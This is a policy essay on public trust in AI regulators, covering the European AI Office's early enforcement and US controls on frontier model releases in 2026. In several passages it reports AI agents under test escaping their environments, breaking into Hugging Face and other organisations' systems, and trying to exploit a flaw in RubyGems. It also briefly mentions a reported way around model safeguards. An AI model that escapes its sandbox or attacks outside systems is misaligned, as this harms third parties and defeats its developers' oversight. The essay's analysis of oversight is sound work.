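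Brandon Bartels and Christopher Johnston argue that people compare the Court's rulings with their own politics and update their support accordingly. Davis and Hitt take up Easton's point about time and think that one bad ruling does little damage, but a long run of them destroys stored support, especially when the same party always loses. Most experiments show people a single ruling, so they could not detect this.

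A calculation shows how both camps could be right. Suppose a neutral court rules against a voter's side in half the big cases and a hostile court does so in 90%. The voter starts 95% sure that the court is neutral and updates by Bayes' rule, as the resident near the nuclear plant did.

| Rulings so far | Confidence that the court is neutral |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| One loss | 91% |
| Five losses in a row | 50% |
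| Ten losses in a row | 5% |

A researcher who measured the voter's opinion before and after the first loss would conclude that rulings barely matter. Under the same figures, three wins after the ten losses would restore confidence to 87%, because a hostile court would seldom rule in the voter's favor.

Democrats' support for the Court has not recovered in the same way. They may not have noticed its rulings against the Trump administration. After a term in which the Court rejected several of the administration's arguments, 77% of Democrats still said that it ruled for the administration often or fairly often, compared with 79% two months earlier. Or they may have noticed the rulings but expected little to change, since the justices who decided *Dobbs* remain in the majority.

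Davis and Hitt's own evidence is a strong correlation between approval of the Court and stored support for it. Among 1,576 people, stored support was 0.62 higher at the highest level of approval than at the lowest, on a scale from 0 to 1, after controlling for party, views on abortion and much else. But both attitudes were measured in one survey, so we can't tell from the correlation which came first. Their approval scale also includes questions about general feelings, such as whether the Court makes people fear for democracy. Someone with that fear would probably want to curb the Court, so a strong correlation was more likely than if they had asked about particular cases.

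The *Dobbs* studies show that decisions can affect stored support. They don't settle whether one shocking ruling caused most of the loss or only completed a decline that years of partisan conflict had begun.

### What a regulator lacks

Even a weakened Court has advantages over an AI oversight body. In the Verasight survey, 55% of respondents said that the Court should decide what the constitution means even when most people disagree. Only 33% wanted "bureaucrats" to have a lot or a moderate amount of power over policy, while 55% wanted them to have little or none. Just 9% thought that officials in their own state acted purely in the public interest, and 47% thought those officials were advancing their own ideology. The word "bureaucrat" invites hostile answers, and the questions are not equivalent, but the gap is wide.

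A regulator also lacks the robes and ceremony that may have protected the Court. It can't rely on satisfying one group after another, because few people hear about the flaws it makes developers fix, whereas every lawsuit has a winner who usually knows they won. A legislature can also abolish a regulator by ordinary law, while abolishing the Supreme Court would take a constitutional amendment.

Alexander Hamilton wrote that the courts would have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", whereas the European AI Office can fine a company that ignores it. The Office therefore needs less goodwill from the companies it regulates. It still needs some from the public, because elected politicians decide its budget and powers, and the companies can lobby them.

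Davis and Hitt think stored support breaks down when the same social group is disappointed again and again. This could happen to an AI regulator if its decisions always seemed to favour large developers or one political party. The Court's public support survived *Bush v. Gore* partly because its earlier rulings had gone both ways. A new regulator has no such record, so people may assume its first few decisions are typical.

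## The European AI Office in its first months of enforcement

The European AI Office had no enforcement record when its first crisis came, whereas the Supreme Court had more than two centuries of rulings behind it when it decided *Dobbs*. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Office's powers to investigate and fine developers took effect on 2 August.

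No one seems to have surveyed Europeans about the Office before and after these events, so the evidence on how its choices affect trust comes from other institutions.

### Who knew before the public did

On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed them privately before going public. Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, quotes one official saying the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally".

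Brando Benifei, an Italian politician who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament as a rapporteur, gave a different impression. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, he complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post, and he urged the Office to use its powers more actively.

Both accounts could be true, because the officials spoke for the Commission and Benifei sits in the Parliament. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI had notified the Office of the Hugging Face break-in, which supports the officials' account. But the officials did not say how much notice they had received, so it is unclear whether they had time to ask questions and prepare a statement.

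Private notice is useful because a hacked organisation may need time to close the hole before other attackers hear about it, and a company may tell a regulator more if it doesn't expect its words to be published. The drawback is that the public hears the news from the company. In Fennis and Stroebe's experiments, companies with poor reputations gained trust by announcing their own failures. In July the AI companies came forward first, and the Commission could only add that it had already known.

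Managers in the nuclear experiments lost the most trust when they missed a danger and kept quiet about it. The July case was much milder because the companies had failed rather than the Office, which could not yet compel anyone to act, and officials volunteered that they had known. Still, outsiders can't tell a regulator that knows and says nothing from one that doesn't know, and Benifei's complaint may reflect that confusion.

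### Four legal tools

The AI Act gives the Office four tools of increasing severity. By 6 December 2026 it had used only the first.

| Tool | What it allows | Use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers from a developer | Requests in August and again in the autumn |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model directly or through independent experts, with access to source code if necessary | None announced |
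| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Require a developer to follow the rules or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None announced |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The Office can send an information request without accusing a company of anything. It can evaluate a model only if the company's answer is insufficient or if the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, formally alerts it to a large-scale risk. Before requesting access to a model or ordering a company to make changes, the Office can hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue, in which the company explains its tests and safeguards.

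Christoph calculates that a fine of 3% of turnover for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, points out in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that misleading answers can also bring a fine. According to Euractiv, the Commission would treat companies that do not answer more gently, repeating the request before considering a fine.

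Few people are available to do this work. In July, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) put a new monitoring team at 38 people, and in September the *New York Times* counted about 40 in the Office's AI safety unit. These are probably much the same people as the 36 that Stan counted. Pour Demain, a policy organisation, has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

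The Office has some outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a tool for public complaints, a secure channel for whistleblowers, and a channel for businesses that build products on somebody else's model. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. National authorities can't take over much of the work, because the Office alone supervises general-purpose models. Many of those authorities are not ready for their own duties either. By March, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point.

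### The first letters

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. That date fits an interview Euractiv published on 26 August in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Some accounts give 29 August, which is too late to be right.

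Accounts also differ on how many companies received requests. The figure of more than 30 is for companies asked about copyright, which were developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models received the safety questions, but Virkkunen did not say how many.

The safety questions covered how developers stop people or an AI from stealing a model, and how much access they give outside evaluators. The Office also asked what companies do with safety recommendations from outsiders and how they monitor a model after its release. Some leading developers received no request because, Virkkunen said, the Commission had already had a very close dialogue with them in recent months.

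She declined to name the recipients. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the French company Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately. On 9 October, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) carried a news agency report of an interview with Virkkunen. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), which draws on the same interview, says she named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and added that several unnamed Chinese firms had also received binding requests.

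It was reasonable for the AI Office to withhold the companies' names at first. A request for information is not an accusation, but news that Brussels was questioning a company could drive away customers even if the company's answers were satisfactory. The studies of police who disbelieved suspects suggest that a regulator could easily gain public approval by naming companies, while harming any that had done nothing wrong.

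But secrecy also prevents the public from checking whether the Office treats companies alike. In August, the public could not tell whether Mistral, the leading European developer, had received the same questions as its American rivals. This matters in Washington too, because President Trump had threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. A list that included Chinese and European companies would have helped the Office answer any charge that it was singling out Americans. As with the Supreme Court, people need to know whom the decisions concern to see that they do not always go against the same group.

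Releasing two names in an interview seven weeks later had the disadvantages of both approaches. OpenAI and Anthropic got the publicity that secrecy would have spared them, and the public still had no full list. The Office handled the content of its questions better. On 9 October Virkkunen also described the topics of the first requests to the Scientific Panel, and Constantin (2026) notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that one question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Outsiders can use these topics to judge whether the Office is asking about the right things, regardless of who received the letters.

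### Incidents that OpenAI did not report

On 11 September, independent security researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the attempts. A week later, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report.

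Whether OpenAI should have done so depends on what counts as a serious incident. The Act defines one as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of the EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

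Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the Office "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice gives signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, five days to make a first report after learning of a serious cybersecurity breach and two days after learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure.

The definition depends on results, so an agent's escape from a test doesn't count if it does no lasting damage, even though it may be the best available warning of a worse escape. Aviation regulators, by contrast, collect reports of near misses because those are much more common than crashes.

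The threshold is also vague. The Act does not specify how much harm to property is serious, or whether a few hours of intrusion into a company's servers counts as harm to property. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Euractiv lists three OpenAI incidents, of which the company had reported only the Hugging Face break-in. The other two were the RubyGems incident and a case in which OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Those two look less serious, so the omissions may have been lawful, but they suggest that OpenAI reads the duty narrowly.

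A company can also only report incidents it knows about. OpenAI said it could not confirm what the researchers alleged, and it may have been telling the truth. If so, the reporting duty failed because the company's monitoring had failed, and a stricter definition would not have helped.

The reporting duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year. The RubyGems incident and the July break-ins happened during that year, and it isn't clear whether the Commission can fine a company for something it did or failed to report then.

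### Relying on the companies' own accounts

The Office depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it, and the RubyGems incident shows the weakness of that arrangement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders that criticises this dependence. The letter's signatories, who include Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, say that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about matters such as test results and computing power.

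The SEC's failure to expose Madoff and Chubu Electric's understated earthquake data support them.

The Office has not simply accepted what companies say. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the July incidents. According to Constantin's summary, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In early September, the Commission had also warned developers to take incident reporting seriously.

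In the interview published in October, Virkkunen also said that the companies' warnings about the dangers of AI might be partly marketing, and that a company that thinks its system is very dangerous should not put it on the market.

The Office can also defend asking developers first on practical grounds. With about 40 people, it cannot watch every laboratory's experiments, and the law makes developers responsible for finding and reducing risks. Asking is also quick, and a false answer would expose the developer to a fine. But the threat of a fine deters false answers only if the Office can detect them. The obvious ways to check an answer are staff interviews, whistleblowers and model evaluations. McNeil reports that the Commission can interview a company's staff during an investigation, but it has not announced any interviews or model evaluations.

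### Does the Act cover a model under test?

In October the argument moved to whether the Act applied to the July incidents at all. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model's release, and both companies were testing models when the break-ins happened. Lawyers whom Euronews consulted doubted that the Act covered the incidents. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the *New York Times* called the Hugging Face breach a murky area for enforcement.

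The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for trials that test a system's intended purpose outside a laboratory. Nobody intended these models to break into Hugging Face, so the fact that they attacked a real company does not settle whether the exemption applies.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking have suggested the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The breach of the Act would then be the poor risk assessment rather than the test itself. The case would be stronger if the models that escaped were versions of ones already on sale, because the developer would already have duties regarding them.

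If the lawyers are right, the Act has a serious gap, since an unreleased model could break into other companies' systems without its developer breaching the Act. Other laws, such as those against hacking, might still apply.

The dispute makes it risky for the Office to open a case, because the EU's courts could overturn a fine. Losing its first big case would be an early public failure, and early breaches did the most lasting damage in Lount and colleagues' games. But those games tested selfish behaviour, and losing an argument about the scope of a law is at worst a failure of competence. Many people would probably blame the law or the companies rather than the Office.

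Delay also has risks. If another model under test caused serious harm while the Commission was still deciding whether it had jurisdiction, the public would probably remember the delay as a missed warning and care little about Article 2. The Commission could reduce that risk by publicly explaining how it interprets the exemption, whether or not it opens a case.

### Questions before force

The Commission's language has been tougher than its actions. At a press briefing on 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the companies to bring their advanced models under control. He added that "the AI Act is fully enforced" and that the Commission could withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over particular incidents before. But the Commission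 would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU, so Europeans who had read about the agents could not learn from it whether the same models were on sale there.

According to Stanciuc, the Commission sent further requests in October, asking whether the summer's break-ins had affected any organisations in the EU. In November a Commission spokesperson said that the latest questions covered how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

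Critics want the Office to go further. The open letter calls for it to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

Before August, the Commission had no power to compel developers and had to rely on persuasion, which could be slow. Mätzler describes its approach in that period as very cooperative. According to The Next Web, Anthropic agreed only in June to let the EU examine its Mythos model, after months of requests.

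The case for starting with questions is that a regulator should know what happened before it punishes anyone. Tyler's work on procedural fairness suggests that companies will accept a decision more readily if the Office has heard them first, although a company with good lawyers may still fight a large fine. Negotiation can also produce safety changes sooner than a case that spends years in court. Virkkunen has said that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders and are likely to recur, and she is pursuing international rules as well as enforcement.

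Political caution may also play a part. The *New York Times* reported in September that the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to toughen AI regulation, given the economic and geopolitical risks of acting alone. If people come to believe that fear of American tariffs is holding the Office back, they will see its patience as weakness or worse, even if its legal reasons are sound.

Letters do little to change that impression, because a timid regulator sends letters too. Suppose a citizen thinks the Office is equally likely to be determined or timid. The citizen assumes that after break-ins like those in July, a determined regulator would send formal questions 95% of the time and a timid one 80%. The citizen also assumes that a determined regulator would open formal proceedings within six months 60% of the time and a timid one 15%, and updates by Bayes' rule.

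| What the citizen sees | Confidence that the Office is determined (from 50%) |
|---|---|
| Formal questions | 54% |
| Formal proceedings within six months | 80% |
| No proceedings within six months | 32% |

These figures are invented, but they show how trust asymmetry can reverse for a regulator's own actions. Opening proceedings raises confidence by 30 points, and failing to open them lowers it by 18, because opening them is rarer and more revealing. But determination is only one part of trustworthiness, and the Office could lose its reputation for competence if it opened a weak case to impress the public.

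Regnier's statement increases the trust the Office could lose by not acting. In Batteux and colleagues' experiment, people lost more trust when events contradicted a confident announcement than when they contradicted a cautious one. Anyone who heard in September that the Act was "fully enforced" could reasonably have expected more than further questions by December. But the threat of a recall may have encouraged OpenAI and Anthropic to answer fully, though the public has no way to know.

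On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. According to Stanciuc's summary, proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

That pace would not be unusual for Brussels. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, which began to apply to the biggest of them in August 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months, and cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that they changed behaviour, because platforms that might have treated the law as a formality saw that the Commission was willing to investigate them.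 The team behind those cases was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience in competition law.

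## The United States: government control over AI model releases in 2026

While the European AI Office spent its first months sending letters under a published law, the US government had already, in one evening, forced a company to withdraw two of its most advanced models. The US government has since set up a system to review new models before release, but has kept the rules private. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the system covers, who has access to the rules, and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute lost access to new American models for 17 days in September.

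### The order of 2 June

In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models.

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", the organisations that get it early. Officials help choose those partners. The order also rules out compulsory licences for new models.

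The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public could wait longer. The tests cover only hacking, so the framework has little to do with most other dangers people associate with AI.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who ordered it not to give any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without a licence. The ban applied worldwide and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

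The letter was what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, a type of export control in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips to China, but it had never used one this broadly.

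Lutnick gave a reason but did not describe the evidence for it. Reuters also saw the letter, and its report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), says officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites press reports that an American company had told senior officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards.

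Anthropic disputed the danger that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, that this had exposed only minor flaws, and that rival models could find them too. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

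On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access the next day. DW reports that Lutnick wrote in a letter explaining the decision, which Reuters also saw, that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was still unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

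Anthropic added filters that blocked more hacking-related requests but also sent some ordinary coding work to an older model. The original safeguards may have been too weak, as officials thought, or Anthropic, with two products off the market, may have accepted filters it considered unnecessary. Outsiders can't tell which, because neither side has published the tests that would settle the question.

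Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision beforehand and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners and told customers that the government had asked it to do so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, reports that the company did not want this government control over access to become permanent. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Conner, Center for American Progress) cites an 8 July Axios report that the administration had approved a broad launch.

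Officials have described their role inconsistently. When Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic, he wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Less than three weeks later, a White House official told CNBC that it does not provide approvals for releases by private companies. The same report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites two people who said the administration had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves.

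The White House presented the finished framework to companies on 4 August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details. People briefed on the meetings told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. It excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. This is an odd gap for a security measure, because a developer cannot recall downloaded copies the way it can switch off a closed model.

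In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups urged the president on 9 September to release the framework's text. In early November, the technology news site The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

### An accord with deadlines

The administration has been more open about a second arrangement. On 29 September six companies signed an accord at the White House on "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. Its terms include internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the event, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026) summed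 up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

In October, Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a task force on AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

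| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan and dates for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Bring minimum standards for the controls into force |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

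The controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement that Reuters quotes in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The July break-ins closely fit that description.

The promises are voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. Published deadlines will still let anyone check in January whether OpenAI has hired an auditor, whereas nobody outside the framework can check whether officials followed it. But hiring an auditor is weak evidence of safety, because a careless company can hire one too. A superficial audit that finds nothing can even do harm, as the SEC's examinations of Madoff did by reassuring his investors.

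### The argument for speed and secrecy

The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private, so the case for secrecy has to be inferred from the order and from how export controls usually work.

Publishing a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards would help attackers copy it. Publishing the NSA's tests could also let a developer train a model to score just below the threshold, and would show foreign governments which abilities worry American officials most. Companies also have secrets to protect, and are more likely to hand over an unreleased model if officials keep it confidential, as the order requires.

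The need for speed is a stronger argument for the June action. An American agency normally publishes a draft rule, invites comments and answers them, which takes months at best. If officials believed that foreign spies could get hold of a powerful hacking tool that weekend, a private letter was one of the few options they had. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave the department's fears a factual basis, and that the department could still write narrower rules later. Even the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and harsh critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

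Others like the order's design but want it to have legal force. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order provides the framework for a workable system and that its flaw was leaving participation voluntary.

These arguments justify keeping test questions and ways around safeguards secret, but they don't justify hiding who makes a decision, how long a review may last, or how a company can contest the result. The argument from speed also weakens with time, and by December the administration had had six months to write public rules.

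### The argument against

Critics first complain that there is no stated test for which models need review. Without definitions of "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk", a developer can't know in advance whether a model needs review, and a voter can't judge whether officials treated two companies alike. Semafor found that companies feared firms left out of the briefings would know too little about the process to volunteer. Fortune (2026) adds that much of the industry doesn't know who the trusted partners are.

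When the government doesn't give its reasons, people speculate about them. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, when it moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Just Security notes that some people therefore suspected the government of singling Anthropic out in June, and that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by explaining the threat publicly. The Center for American Progress describes a worse possibility, in which an administration secretly gives early access to the Republican National Committee but not to its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the objection is that under secret rules nobody would find out if it did.

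Companies also have few ways to appeal. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the law under which people usually challenge federal agencies in court. Legion LegalTech, a software company that used Fable 5 and has staff in Canada, sued anyway, arguing in part that the letter exceeded the government's legal powers. The company has an arguable case. Mayer Brown points out that the department published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power to control such use.

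A separate Just Security article argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a compulsory system without a statute. On this view, calling the framework "voluntary" avoids the need for one.

These critics have different political outlooks. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, argued on 26 June that the voluntary programme had become a preapproval system in practice. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that it looked likely to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy" consisting of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

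### What the evidence predicts

None of the studies in earlier sections tested a regulator that took a drastic step, reversed it and published no reasons, so the prediction below extrapolates from findings about other institutions.

In the closest laboratory study, a false alarm at a nuclear plant raised trust in managers when they were open about it and barely changed trust when they were not. The June withdrawal falls between these two cases, because everyone could see that the models were gone but the explanation came mainly from Anthropic, the company subject to the controls. When regulators paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, they gave a fuller explanation, including how many cases of the clotting disorder they had found and among how many doses. The public never saw equivalent figures for the controls on Anthropic, which lasted 18 days.

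The silence matters more if people think an honest agency would have spoken. Suppose a citizen who updates by Bayes' rule thinks officials were equally likely to have acted on good evidence or from some other motive, and that officials with another motive would publish convincing reasons afterwards 20% of the time.

| How often officials with good evidence would explain themselves | Confidence if they publish reasons | Confidence if they do not |
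|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 78% | 27% |
| 25% of the time, because the evidence is usually secret | 56% | 48% |

These invented figures illustrate how an agency that stays silent loses little trust when people accept that it had to, and much more when they don't. Anthropic had already described the method in general terms in June, which made it harder to argue that any explanation would help attackers. Officials may have had other evidence that really was secret, and the second row applies to citizens who believe they did.

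Most people probably didn't follow the details, so the average effect on public trust is likely to be small. The effect is also likely to differ between groups, as reactions to the vaccine pause differed between people who trusted the CDC and people who did not. Since a president's appointees made the June decision, the split would probably follow party lines, with Republicans more inclined to see the decision as a firm defence of national security and Democrats to see it as a vendetta.

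The damage should be greater among AI developers, who know exactly what happened. The June letter did badly on procedural fairness because Anthropic had no chance to answer the evidence before the order took effect. Companies have complied so far, but OpenAI objected while doing so, two weeks after watching a rival lose its best products. That looks more like caution than a belief that the government had the right to decide, and a company that obeys out of caution may stop when it thinks it can win in court.

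The suspicion most dangerous to the government is that officials punished a company they disliked. In the study of the accountant's tax return, people forgave a mistake much more readily than a deliberate wrong. If the public thought officials had overestimated the danger, a correction would probably repair most of the harm, but an apology would do much less if it thought they had acted out of dislike. Without published reasons, citizens have to guess which explanation is true.

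### What pollsters have measured

There is little data to test the predictions. Few if any pollsters have asked the same Americans about the government's handling of AI before and after the June withdrawal, and the best figures by party predate all of these events. In Pew's 2025 survey, 54% of Republicans and Republican-leaning respondents trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic-leaning respondents.

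That 18-point gap probably has more to do with who was president than with AI. For decades, Americans have tended to trust the federal government more when their party holds the White House. The gap doesn't measure what either group thinks of the framework or the accord, and it may reverse after an election even if the rules stay the same.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that Americans in December 2025 preferred government authority to self-regulation. This may be a problem for the accord, which relies on companies to form their own teams, hire their own auditors and set their own standards. But respondents were comparing short descriptions, and the accord did not yet exist. Nobody has measured whether government involvement makes the accord more acceptable than ordinary self-regulation, or whether people who distrust this administration think its involvement makes matters worse.

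## Choosing what to disclose, how to handle incidents and whom to sanction first

Without polls on real AI regulators, this section applies the evidence to an invented one. Suppose a medium-sized country founds an agency whose 80 staff test advanced models, publish warnings and can fine developers. Most citizens have barely heard of it. In its first two years, its testers make ten significant mistakes, such as approving safeguards that users soon get around, and managers must decide each time whether to tell the public. They must also decide when to warn people about a dangerous model and which company to punish first.

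### When it pays to admit a mistake

The earlier calculation about hidden misses, in which exposure lost three times as much trust as admission, works for any ratio. If an agency loses one unit of trust by admitting a mistake and k units by being caught hiding it, admission loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is greater than 1/k. When k is 4, the threshold is 25%.

That can be an argument for secrecy. If a hidden mistake has a 10% chance of being exposed, the agency loses 0.4 units on average by hiding it and one unit by admitting it. Over ten mistakes, it would lose an average of 4 units by hiding them all and 10 by admitting them all.

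But one exposure may lead to others, because journalists who find one cover-up will look for more. The chance that at least one of the ten mistakes comes out is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the first exposure led to the other nine, the agency would lose 40 units. It would then lose 26 units on average by hiding everything, compared with 10 by admitting everything.

| Cost of exposure compared with admission (k) | Chance of exposure per mistake above which openness pays, if each mistake stays separate | The same, if one exposure uncovers all ten |
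|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 67% | 10% |
| 2 times | 50% | 7% |
| 4 times | 25% | 3% |
| 8 times | 13% | 1% |

An agency can't lose more trust than it has, so the exposure of ten concealed incidents at once may not do ten times as much damage as the exposure of one. If each incident has a 10% chance of exposure and one exposure reveals all ten, disclosure still preserves more trust on average when the whole scandal would do more damage than about 15 separate admissions.

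The fourfold figure is an assumption. Eiser and White give no separate averages for hidden and admitted misses in their nuclear experiment, but the scores calculated earlier from their other averages imply a ratio of about three. The experiment was small and used invented events, so the ratio for an AI regulator could easily be two or eight. The table suggests that the exact ratio matters less than whether mistakes become public together.

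The ratio also depends on the kind of failure. As with the accountant's tax return, admitting an oversight should damage trust much less than admitting a deliberate wrong. Managers who rely on this calculation therefore have the least reason to disclose deliberate wrongs, which the public most needs to hear about.

Managers may also judge the risk of exposure over too short a period. If a hidden mistake has a 3% chance of coming out each year, the chance is 9% over three years and 26% over ten. A director who expects to leave after three years can rationally hide a mistake that the agency would do better to admit.

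### What people make of an explanation

An agency can also publish the reasons for its ordinary decisions. Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues, in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, tested this on 1,546 Dutch adults, using the real regulators for schools, health care and financial markets. A control group read only a general description of one regulator. Everyone else also read that it had caught an organisation breaking the rules, given it a second chance, and later imposed a sanction. Some of them were also told how the regulator had reached the decision, some why, some both and some neither.

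People who read about the case trusted the school and health regulators more than the control group did. For the financial regulator, the difference could be due to chance. The effect was small, since what people read accounted for about 2% of the variation in their trust.

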